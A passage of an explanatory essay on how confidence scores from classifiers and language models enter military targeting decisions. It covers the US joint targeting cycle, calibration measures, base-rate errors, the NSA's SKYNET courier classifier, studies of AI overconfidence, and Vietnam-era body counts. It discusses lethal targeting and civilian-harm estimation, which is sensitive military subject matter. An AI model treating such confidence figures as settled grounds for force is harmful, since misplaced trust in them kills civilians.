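# Confidence numbers from AI models in lethal decisions, and who answers for them

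## What confidence numbers are and where they enter a decision to use force

Military staffs now use artificial intelligence to search images, intercepted signals and databases for people and places they might attack. The software often attaches numbers to what it finds, and officers use those numbers when they decide whether to fire. Critics worry that officers give the numbers more weight than is justified, and that using them weakens the sense, or even the fact, that some person is responsible for the result.

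In a hypothetical case, an analyst is looking at an aerial image in which software has drawn a box around a long, low building and labeled it "military, 0.94". The analyst has one minute to decide whether to pass the building on as a possible target. The screen does not show what the 0.94 measures, and it could plausibly be any of at least six things.

### Six readings of one figure

The figure is most likely a confidence score, the raw output of a classifier, which is a program that sorts images into categories its makers chose in advance. The program computes a quantity for each category from the pixels, then converts these quantities into fractions that add up to 1. With only two categories, military and civilian, the conversion usually amounts to the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the military quantity minus the civilian one. A difference of 2.75 gives 0.94. Doubling the quantities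 would leave every building in the same category but raise this building's score to 0.996, and halving them would lower it to 0.80. So a program can sort well and still produce scores that don't match how often it is right. The fractions also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so even a photograph of a cloud would get a "military" score and a "civilian" score.

The analyst presumably wants 0.94 to be a probability, meaning that about 94 of every hundred buildings with this label and score are military. Engineers can test this on buildings whose use they already know. A score that passes is calibrated, but it may not stay calibrated in a region where military buildings are much rarer than in the test.

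The 0.94 may instead be the system's average accuracy, which the supplier measured once and now prints beside every box. Suppose the software labelled 940 of 1,000 test buildings correctly, and the 60 it got wrong were all the schools in the test, which it labelled military. The average would still be 94%, but it would be useless to an analyst looking at a school.

On a ranked list, 0.94 might mean only that the building ranks above 94% of the other entries. If most of those entries are wrong, the ones at the top can be wrong too. Military lists also rank targets by their importance to the commander's plan, so a headquarters can rank very high even if nobody has firmly located it.

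If the figure is a prediction of civilian deaths, 0.94 is a number of people rather than a share, averaged over the possible outcomes. A 94% chance of killing one person and a 2% chance of killing 47 both give that average, so a commander would want to know which one applies.

The newest kind of confidence number is one that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, states in its answer. It can answer a question about the building and add that it is 94% sure. It produces that phrase the same way it produces the rest of the answer, by predicting likely text. Developers can train a model so that such phrases track how often its answers are right, but the analyst cannot tell from the phrase alone whether they succeeded.

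### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Even if the 0.94 is a probability, it doesn't measure the quality of the evidence behind it, which US intelligence agencies assess separately. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, sets out seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). A figure of 94% falls just inside "very likely". Analytic confidence depends instead on the logic and evidence under the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

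Suppose a warehouse and a garage each have a 94% likelihood of being military. Analysts base the warehouse estimate on this week's images, intercepted calls and a source who has been inside, but the garage estimate on a ten-year-old database entry. A fresh look would probably change the garage estimate much more than the warehouse estimate, and a commander who hears only "94%" cannot tell that the fresh look is worth waiting for. Analysts can also have high analytic confidence in a middling likelihood, just as someone who has examined a coin carefully can be very confident that heads has a 50% chance.

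A confidence score differs from a statement of analytic confidence. The classifier computes the score from the image and may not account for the image's age or the chance that the enemy has disguised the building. Software could display those factors next to the score, but the analyst in the invented case sees a single figure and may well read it as a statement of analytic confidence too. ODNI wrote its rule to prevent that confusion in analytic products, though a label on a map may not count as one.

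### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The analyst's software is a decision-support system, which sorts information and recommends options while a person formally decides. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes autonomous weapons, by contrast, as able to select targets and take lethal action with varying degrees of human involvement. With decision support, a person must order any attack on the building, so the number affects the outcome by influencing that person.

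The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The US military uses it in every combatant command, or regional theater, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (the US command for the Middle East) reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. It describes the language model Claude as an interface that links Maven's parts and does not itself recommend targets.

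The line between advising and deciding is clear on paper but much less clear in practice. A person who gets a minute per building and approves nearly everything decides in name only, and the pressure is to allow even less time. Tucker (2026) described one effort to speed up targeting in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Oliverio (2026) reported concerns about that speed from a hearing in Washington in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

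### The targeting cycle

A US strike normally results from a longer process called the joint targeting cycle. The 2018 edition of the US targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, divides the cycle into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. According to Amoussou (2026), the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. Amoussou's article, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, draws on Bloomberg's reporting of internal documents.

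**Phase 1, objectives and guidance.** The commander sets objectives, priorities and the criteria staff will use to identify targets. No building has a confidence number yet, but this is the natural place to set thresholds, the scores or probabilities above which a system flags a target or a person may act. A related limit is the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), the manual for estimating civilian harm, the cut-off value comes from the rules of engagement or from policy guidance by the president or the defense secretary.

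**Phase 2 is target development and prioritization.** Staff divide an enemy system, such as air defense or fuel supply, into parts and grade each part by its importance, its vulnerability, and how long the enemy would need to repair it. They open an electronic folder for each possible target. The analyst's minute, classifier scores, and spoken estimates all fall in this phase, because this is where a person or a program first proposes that a building is military.

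Intelligence agencies may then vet the proposal, where they can state their analytic confidence. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterization or of mixed civilian and military use, because vetting everything would overstretch the agencies. A high score could lead staff to think a building carries little risk of mischaracterization, and so to skip the check that might catch a wrong label.

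A board must still validate the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validated targets are then ranked on a prioritized list. If the list is longer than the available forces can cover, staff draw a cut line across it. The line's position depends on resources, so being above it does not make a building more certain to be a military target.

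In **phase 3, capabilities analysis**, staff match weapons to targets. Models give a probability of damage, the chance that a given weapon does the intended harm. Staff also estimate harm to civilians, using a method with five levels of analysis, the fifth of which produces a casualty figure. If that figure exceeds the cut-off value, the strike needs higher approval. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still allots five days to the estimation method and requires 80% on each of two exams.

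The Joint Chiefs of Staff call these estimates "perishable" and warn analysts and commanders against treating the values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Analysts estimate how many civilians will die only after establishing that staff have positively identified the target, so the casualty figure depends on that identification being correct.

Suppose the casualty figure for the building in the invented case is zero, because no civilians live nearby, and suppose that 0.94 is a true probability. If the remaining 6% is the chance that the building is a school where a strike would kill 50 people, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.06 × 50 = 3, even though the screen would show zero.

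**Phase 4, commander's decision and force assignment.** Planners bring together the target data, the weapon calculations, the casualty estimate and a calculation of likely losses on the way. The loss calculation gives a probability of arrival, which staff may multiply by the probability of damage. A 0.9 chance of arriving and a 0.8 chance of doing the damage on arrival give a combined chance of 0.72. A commander might then see 0.94, 0.72 and 0 in one briefing, where only the 0.94 concerns whether the building is military. Staff also condense long folders into short briefs at this stage, and they probably keep figures more often than doubts about where the figures came from.

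The casualty estimate helps the commander judge proportionality, the rule of war that forbids attacks if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that where civilians may die, the decision will not come "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". The word "solely" leaves open how much weight the numbers get.

In **phase 5, mission planning and execution**, units must identify the target again, by sight or by sensor, and check that striking it still serves the plan. Confidence scores from live sensors can enter the decision at this point. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff compress the earlier work into whatever time they have. The same general standards apply, but the doctrine allows for less detail about the target before the strike.

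**Phase 6, combat assessment.** Staff estimate what the strike did, and the result feeds the next round. They can now compare forecasts with outcomes for the first time, which is how a military would learn whether its scores are reliable. Defense One lists both generating targets and assessing strike damage among Maven's core functions. If both relied on the same faulty data, a wrong label could remain uncorrected after the building was destroyed, and the strike would be recorded as a success.

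### What makes a decision irreversible

Nearly every step in the cycle is reversible. Staff can take a building off a list, and a commander can cancel a mission. A decision is irreversible when nothing can restore what it destroyed. Compensation and punishment, for example, cannot bring back the dead. A strike becomes irreversible when the crew releases the weapon, or at impact if they can still divert it after release.

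The usefulness of an uncertain number depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. If a spam filter wrongly flags a message with a confidence of 0.94, the user can retrieve it and the filter can improve. When a system mislabels a target with the same confidence and a strike follows, a correction can help only people who might be hit later. Even that correction may never come, because the explosion can destroy the evidence that the label was wrong.

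Waiting can be irreversible too, because a missile launcher hidden in the building may fire and kill people while the analyst asks for another image. So irreversibility does not by itself favor holding fire. It does raise the value of anything the staff can learn before the last moment, and it makes the difference between a launcher that may move within the hour and a depot that will still be there next week very important. Dividing the decision into steps also creates a risk, because the analyst who passes the building on takes a step that somebody later can undo, and each person down the line can think the same until the crew releases the weapon.

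### Authority and responsibility

How far people should trust a confidence number depends on how accurate such numbers have been, and on whether people already give them more weight than that record supports. The question of responsibility is whether anyone feels answerable for the deaths, and whether anyone actually is.

Calibrating a model's confidence numbers and establishing who answers for a strike are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Suppose a model gives a building a 0.94 probability of being a military target, and its scores are perfectly calibrated. About six in a hundred strikes on buildings with that score would still hit something that was not military. Responsibility for those strikes may be unclear, because the analyst may believe that the software chose the target while the commander believes that the analyst checked it. Now suppose the 0.94 is worthless,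 but a commander trusts it, orders the strike, signs the order and accepts the judgment of a court. Everybody knows who answers for the deaths, but they still happened because of a bad number.

Whether a commander deserves blame for relying on a confidence number depends partly on whether the reliance was reasonable, and so on how reliable the number had proved by then. US doctrine leaves little doubt about formal responsibility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that when intelligence agencies vet a target, their responses clarify risk and uncertainty and are not meant "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". On that view, vetting gives a commander more information without reducing the commander's responsibility.

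## What a score does and does not tell the person who acts on it

Engineers measure the reliability of scores in several ways, and a system can do perfectly on one measure and still be no help to the analyst.

### Measuring calibration

Let S be the score a system gives a building, and let Y be 1 if the building is military and 0 if it isn't. The system is perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s that it gives. This means that among all the buildings with a score of s, the fraction that are military is s.

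Suppose engineers test a classifier on ten buildings whose use they know. It scores five of them at 0.9, and four of those are military. It scores the other five at 0.6, and two of those are military. Both scores are too high, since the true shares are 0.8 and 0.4.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps. Engineers sort the cases into bins with similar scores, find the gap between the mean score and the true share in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the cases:

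ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − true share in bin b|

For the ten buildings this is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, where zero would be perfect. The answer can change with the choice of bins. The Brier score avoids bins by taking the squared error of each case and averaging:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (score − outcome)²

A military building with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a civilian building with the same score adds 0.81. The sum for all ten buildings is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225, and more than a third of it comes from the one civilian building that the classifier scored at 0.9. A lower Brier score is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

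If the classifier were replaced with a program that gave every building 0.6 without using the images, the ECE would be zero, because six of the ten buildings are military. The program would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the analyst tell which buildings are military. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise warns that a language model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, even though its right and wrong answers get identical scores.

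The Brier score of this empty program is 0.24, only slightly worse than the classifier's. They differ more on a measure of ranking, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen military building has a higher score than a randomly chosen civilian one, counting ties as half. It is 0.71 for the classifier and 0.5 for the empty program, the same as for coin flips.

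### Why a good detector can produce a bad list

Calibration is even less helpful when targets are rare. If 30,000 of a city's one million adults are fighters, the base rate is 3%. A program that gives every adult a score of 0.03 is then calibrated, but its scores are useless for distinguishing fighters from everyone else.

A better system catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 27,000 fighters. It also flags 48,500 civilians, because 5% of 970,000 is a large number. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person is a fighter:

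P(fighter | flag) = (0.90 × 0.03) / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97) ≈ 0.36

About 36% of the list is correct. Civilians outnumber fighters 32 to one, so even a small error rate among them puts more civilians than fighters on the list. Catching more fighters would hardly help, since a system that caught all 30,000 with the same false alarms would still produce a list that was only 38% correct. For the list to be 90% correct, the system could flag only 3,000 civilians along with its 27,000 fighters, a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, or one-sixteenth of the original.

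The flag raises the chance that someone is a fighter from 3% to 36%, which could be very useful to investigators deciding whom to look into. If they put the 75,500 flagged people through a second check with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, the remaining list would be 91% correct. That independence is hard to achieve, though, because two programs that both use phone records will probably both flag the taxi driver who carries fighters around.

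A supplier could describe the system in this example with very different percentages, all of them true:

| What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Fighters whom the system flags | 90% |
| Civilians whom it leaves alone | 95% |
| Everyone in the city whom it sorts correctly | 95% |
| Flagged people who are fighters (the precision of the target list) | 36% |

"90% accurate" could refer to any of these rows. The third is especially misleading, because a program that never flags anybody would be right about 97% of the city. A person approving strikes from the list needs the last row, and can't work it out from the others without the base rate. Journalists reported an error rate of roughly 10% for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected fighters, and the same question arises about what that figure measures.

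### SKYNET

The problem appears on a larger scale in a real search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, described the search in slides from June 2012. The Intercept published the leaked slides as *SKYNET* (2015). The analysts had metadata, the records of when and where people use their phones, for about 55 million phones. They used these records to compute 80 features of each phone's calls and travel, and looked for phones whose users behaved like known couriers.

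The analysts had only seven known couriers to learn from. They held out each one in turn, trained a classifier on the other six, and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from among 100,000 random phones, whose users they assumed were innocent. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the classifier flagged 0.18% of the random phones. After the analysts added more training examples, that rate fell to 0.008%.

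Even these low rates produce many false positives among 55 million phones. A rate of 0.18% gives about 99,000, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pointed out, and 0.008% gives 4,400. The slides don't estimate the number of couriers in Pakistan. If there were 1,000, the classifier would find 500 of them. At the higher rate, about 0.5% of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers, and at the lower rate, about 10% would.

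The rates are based on very few cases. Half of seven couriers is three or four people, and 0.008% of 100,000 phones is eight phones. To get the extra training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A number could presumably get into the training data because a report mentioned its owner in passing, and the travel filter favored the behavior the classifier was meant to detect. The assumption that the randomly sampled phones were innocent could instead make the classifier look worse than it was, since the analysts would have counted any real courier in that sample as a false alarm.

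The classifier ranked phones much better than chance. Its 500 highest-scoring phones included 21 that the agency had already "tasked", meaning selected for surveillance, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It is decent evidence that the scores contained a signal, but a person under surveillance is not necessarily a courier, and the agency had not tasked the other 479 phones.

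Among the phones that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was a phone the analysts attributed to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. Their slide lists his employer and calls him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denies any association with the group. According to his complaint, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarizes in *Zaidan v. Trump*, he interviewed Osama bin Laden before the September 2001 attacks, and his work requires him to travel where terrorists are active and talk often with people connected to them. Phone metadata alone may not distinguish a militant leader's courier from a journalist on his way to interview the leader.

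The slides don't show that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score. The analysts called their results preliminary and did not mention strikes. The NSA may have improved the method, used it or abandoned it. Zaidan sued, arguing that the score had put him on a list of people whom the government may kill. The judge ruled in 2018 that this was "mere speculation presented as a fact", as Courthouse News reported. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains that Zaidan had to give enough facts for a court to infer that he was on the list, and could not. The ruling concerned what he could allege about a secret program, and left open whether the score had put him on the list.

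### What a score leaves out

Even a well-tested score reflects only the data that went into it. A family may have moved into a building since the last image was taken. A fighter may have sold his phone to a cousin, in which case the score would still be based on the fighter's use of the phone, and a missile aimed at it would hit the cousin.

Wrong labels are harder to notice. Suppose the people who labeled the training images marked every walled compound as military, even those that were clinics. The classifier would learn to give walled clinics high scores, and a test against the same people's labels would show it to be well calibrated. The test measures only agreement with the labels, so it can't detect errors in them.

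Conditions also change between the test and the war, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Nicholas Clark, a statistician and former intelligence officer with US special operations units, gives an example in CTC Sentinel (2025). He and his colleagues built a model to find buildings and road intersections in satellite images. When they relied on data from Europe, the model performed "horribly" in North Africa. Clark warns that an advanced algorithm working on messy data may provide only a false sense of certainty.

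A shift in the base rate can do similar damage even if the detector works as before. If the army in the invented city moves its system to a quiet district where three adults in a thousand are fighters, the system will still catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 5% of the others. But now only about 5% of the people on its list will be fighters. The screen may look the same as before, because the program applies the same threshold to the same features.

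The enemy also has a strong reason to make the scores wrong. Fighters who learn that a travel pattern attracts attention can leave their phones at home or give them to someone else, and they can move a headquarters into a building that looks like a school. A test on data from before they adapted cannot measure the errors these changes cause.

### Doubt about the model

A score of 0.94 leaves a 6% chance of error if the model's assumptions hold. The person acting on the score can't tell from the model's output how likely those assumptions are to hold.

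Suppose a commander thinks there is an 80% chance that the classifier works in this region as it did in testing. If it doesn't, the commander would use the local base rate and estimate that 30% of such buildings are military. The overall probability that the building is military is then 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 0.81. The chance of error rises from 6% to 19%, and most of it comes from doubt about the model. The 80% is a rough judgment, but leaving it out means assuming 100%.

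Engineers can catch some of a classifier's failures with software. They can train several versions of it and see where the versions disagree, or have the program warn the analyst when an image looks unlike anything in the training data. These methods will tend to miss the mislabeled clinics, because all the versions learned from the same labels and so will agree.

Clark would rather teach analysts and commanders probabilistic reasoning, especially Bayesian methods, which combine prior knowledge with new evidence. He also reports that he and his colleagues mapped an area of nuclear contamination faster when they sent surveillance drones where their estimates were most uncertain, rather than where the threat seemed highest. The equivalent for the commander with the 0.81 would be to send a drone to look at the building again.

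### How well language models state their own certainty

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. That is a good reason for suspicion, but researchers can test whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the results vary a lot between models.

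ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25%. That comparison is a bit unfair, since a model that is right half the time and honestly says 50% every time would get 0.25. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which no calibrated forecaster could do on average. It must often have been confident and wrong.

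The accuracy of a stated confidence also depends on how hard the question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 somewhat older models gave an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as psychologists had already found in people. In one test, models estimated the age at which a person would die and the chance that the estimate was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average stated chance was 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. Across the whole test, though, models that reason before answering were close to accurate, with an average stated confidence of 53.5% against a true 54.2%. If the pattern carries over to targeting, stated confidence would be most inflated for ambiguous buildings, where an analyst most needs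 it.

A newer model greatly overestimated its success on a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its chance for each. Of the 87 problems left after the researchers removed unsuitable ones, the model solved nine. That is a remarkable result for open research problems, but the model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

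| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513, so the stated probabilities were too high by about 51 percentage points on average. If they had been right and the problems independent, the chance of solving nine or fewer would have been about one in 10^24. Bad luck can't explain the result, so the probabilities must have been wrong. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and the success rate mostly rises down the table. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities could help mathematicians decide which problems to try, but not predict which ones the model would solve.

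The selection of problems probably made the overconfidence worse. The model kept only problems to which it gave a high chance, which favors the ones it overrated. A target list that includes only high-scoring buildings has the same bias, unless engineers have checked the calibration of the high scores in particular.

A model may also contain better information about its own reliability than it conveys to its users. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that three models computed internally with the judgments of people who read the models' explanations. The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' judgments scored 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers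 but no better at spotting errors. When the explanations used phrases such as "I am not sure" that matched the internal probabilities, readers judged the models better, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

Averages can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. A confidence number helps most when the analyst and the model disagree and somebody has to decide which is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in trivia tournaments between teams of expert players and AI systems. When the people and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. In one case, a system reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and gave the wrong chemical element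 with 93% confidence.

Current models make far fewer mistakes than the ones in most of these studies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The study also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model answered all four correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single try, but it answered all 16 correctly only 63% of the time.

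Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so these figures shouldn't be read as error rates for ordinary work, let alone for targeting. The pattern of errors is more worrying than the rates. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries. An analyst who asked the model one of those questions six times would get six wrong answers, and might take the agreement as confirmation.

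Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, often in judging position or direction or in counting objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistent accuracy rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on vision. So extra computing time may do little to help an analyst who asks a model about vehicles half hidden under a roof.

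Only about a fifth of the failed answers included a hedge or an alternative, according to an estimate by the AI judge that sorted the errors. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often correct answers were hedged, so it isn't clear whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

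## How the Pentagon counted the Vietnam War under McNamara

Military staffs relied on doubtful numbers long before software supplied them. The best-known case is the Vietnam War under Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive who was US secretary of defense from 1961 to early 1968. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy" for making decisions based only on what can be measured. His department compared weapons by cost and effect before buying them. It also tried to track the progress of a war without front lines by counting bodies, enemy soldiers, safe villages and wrecked trucks.

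The wartime counts went wrong for three reasons. Sometimes people couldn't see what they were counting, and sometimes they stood to gain from a particular answer. Some counts would have misled commanders even if they had been exact, because victory depended on something else. Better sensors might fix the first problem, but not the incentives or the choice of what to count.

### Systems analysis and the defense budget

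Before McNamara, the Pentagon set its spending through intuition, the trading of favors between the services, and congressional politics, according to American Heritage. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes McNamara's complaint that the services' "so-called requirements bore almost no relation to the real world".

His remedy was systems analysis, which compared military options by their measured cost and effect. Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, describes it as rigorous and preferably quantitative thinking about what a course of action would gain and what resources it would use. Schlesinger was then at the research organization RAND and later became secretary of defense. McNamara built up a Systems Analysis office under the economist Alain Enthoven. Time's *Too Little McNamara?* gives the office's basic mission as estimating how many forces and weapons the country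 needed, and how well they had to perform, given their task and cost.

The analysis fed into a yearly routine, the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS). In planning, officials decided what the armed forces had to be able to do, such as deter a Soviet nuclear attack. In programming, staff grouped weapons by purpose instead of by service, so the Navy's missile submarines competed with the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. They also projected each program's forces and costs several years ahead. In budgeting, they priced the first of those years in detail. *A Study of the Development of Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS)* calls planning the weak link. This is serious because analysts can find the cheapest way to reach a goal without knowing whether it is the right goal.

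One comparison of this kind concerned how many nuclear warheads, each with the force of a million tons of TNT, the United States should be able to land on the Soviet Union. Enthoven and his former assistant K. Wayne Smith printed the estimates in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 72% |
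| 400 | 74 million | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 77% |

Going from 100 warheads to 200 would destroy another 13% of Soviet industry, but going from 400 to 800 would destroy only another 1%, because the extra warheads would fall on smaller and smaller cities. McNamara used these diminishing returns to argue against buying ever more missiles.

The method suited the question because cities don't move, one warhead does about as much damage as another, and the analysts gained nothing by exaggerating the fourth row. But the table doesn't show how much destruction would deter the Soviet leaders. McNamara chose that standard himself rather than calculating it. At one point he set it at a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry, which 200 delivered warheads would roughly meet.

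President Lyndon Johnson liked PPBS enough to order the rest of the government to adopt it in 1965, as Held (1966) describes in *PPBS comes to Washington*. The U.S. Naval Institute reported after two decades that critics still blamed the Pentagon for chronic cost overruns and for strategies that didn't match its resources. Brookings (2021), however, judged that the system's successor had clearly improved on the budgeting of the 1950s, and recommended keeping many of its features.

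### Body counts and the crossover point

A general in a conventional war can show progress on a map. The United States wanted to preserve South Vietnam, whose government already held the contested land in theory, so there was little to show. General William Westmoreland, who led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), fought a war of attrition instead. He aimed to reach the crossover point, at which the enemy loses people faster than it can replace them:

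killed + disabled + captured + deserted > recruited in the South + sent from the North

The Johnson administration gave Westmoreland this goal in writing early in 1966. In April 1967 he told Johnson that his forces appeared to have reached the crossover point everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces.

The estimate for the left side of the formula depended heavily on the body count, the reported number of enemy dead. After a fight, soldiers counted the bodies they could find, their company radioed the number to its battalion, and each headquarters passed a total upward until it reached MACV. Often there were no bodies to count, because the enemy carried away many of its dead and because pilots and artillery observers estimated deaths from a distance. Two units could also claim the same bodies. MACV's rules told units to count males of fighting age and anyone else known to have carried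 arms, so a 25-year-old farmer killed in the crossfire qualified as enemy dead.

Officers also had reasons to report high numbers. An officer typically commanded a battalion for about six months, and his superiors could compare his body count with those of neighboring battalions much more easily than they could check it. When the Army studied its professional standards in 1970, junior officers described being given quotas and sent back to recount until they had enough bodies. One company commander said that after a battle in which 78 Americans died, the survivors found 10 enemy bodies, and that Westmoreland had the figure changed to 475.

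The pressure changed who counted as an enemy. Philip Caputo, a Marine officer who later became a journalist, remembered the rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC" (Viet Cong, the communist forces in the South). Where commanders had declared free-fire zones, official reports did not distinguish dead fighters from dead civilians. In March 1968, US soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, and the Army first reported the massacre as a battle with 128 enemy dead.

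Operation Speedy Express is the clearest large example. From December 1968 to May 1969, after McNamara had left office, the 9th Infantry Division fought in the crowded Mekong Delta under Major General Julian Ewell, who was enthusiastic about statistics. It reported about 10,900 enemy dead, more than 40 for every American killed, but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The division explained that soldiers often couldn't search for weapons because helicopters and night patrols had done much of the killing, and that many guerrillas didn't carry one. Both explanations are plausible in a landscape of canals and flooded fields, but they can hardly account for the whole gap. The Army's inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of them had died and been counted as enemy dead, only 36 to 54% of the reported total would have been enemies. Nobody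 knows how many civilians were counted this way, because the division's reports had no way to record such a mistake.

The generals had little faith in these reports. Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who answered, 61% said that units often inflated the body count. One called it "a fake – totally worthless", and another blamed the "incredible interest" that McNamara and Westmoreland took in it. The generals answered after the war had been lost, when it was easier to disown the count, but their criticism is more believable because many of them had been responsible for the reports.

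American deaths were much easier to count, since units knew their own men by name. *The War in Numbers* finds the weekly, monthly and yearly figures for Americans killed in combat quite accurate. The daily figures were seriously wrong because they covered only deaths already reported to the office that compiled them. Even with accurate American figures, a kill ratio, which divides enemy dead by American dead, was as unreliable as the count of enemy dead.

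The Pentagon's total for enemy dead may have been about right. It counted 950,765 from 1965 to 1974, though its own officials thought the figure should be cut by 30%, to about 666,000. Vietnam later reported 849,018 military dead from 1955 to 1975, a third of them from causes other than combat, with at least 300,000 more missing. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that deaths the Americans never saw may have made up for deaths they invented. But such errors don't cancel out within a single battalion's report, and generals used those reports to compare units.

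Measurement problems and incentives both distorted the body count, but its deeper fault was that even an exact count would have been a poor guide to who was winning. In a May 1967 memo reproduced in the *Pentagon Papers*, Enthoven told McNamara that the enemy had started the shooting in over 90% of a sample of company-sized firefights. Enemy commanders could therefore limit their losses by fighting less. Enthoven thought they could probably hold losses to about 2,000 a week, or roughly 100,000 a year, however many troops the United States sent. About 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam each year. So the crossover point depended largely on the enemy's choices.

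### The dispute over enemy strength

MACV also had to know the size of the enemy force to tell whether losses were shrinking it. In 1966 MACV estimated communist strength in South Vietnam at about 280,000, including North Vietnamese troops, Viet Cong regulars, guerrillas, part-time village militia and political organizers. Parts of the estimate looked very exact, such as the count of 39,175 political organizers, but nobody had updated it for a long time.

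Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), began comparing the estimate with captured documents. The documents for Binh Dinh province showed about 50,000 guerrillas and militia, while MACV listed about 4,500. Adams concluded that the true national total was probably at least twice MACV's. Most CIA analysts who studied the matter agreed, as did some of MACV's own intelligence officers.

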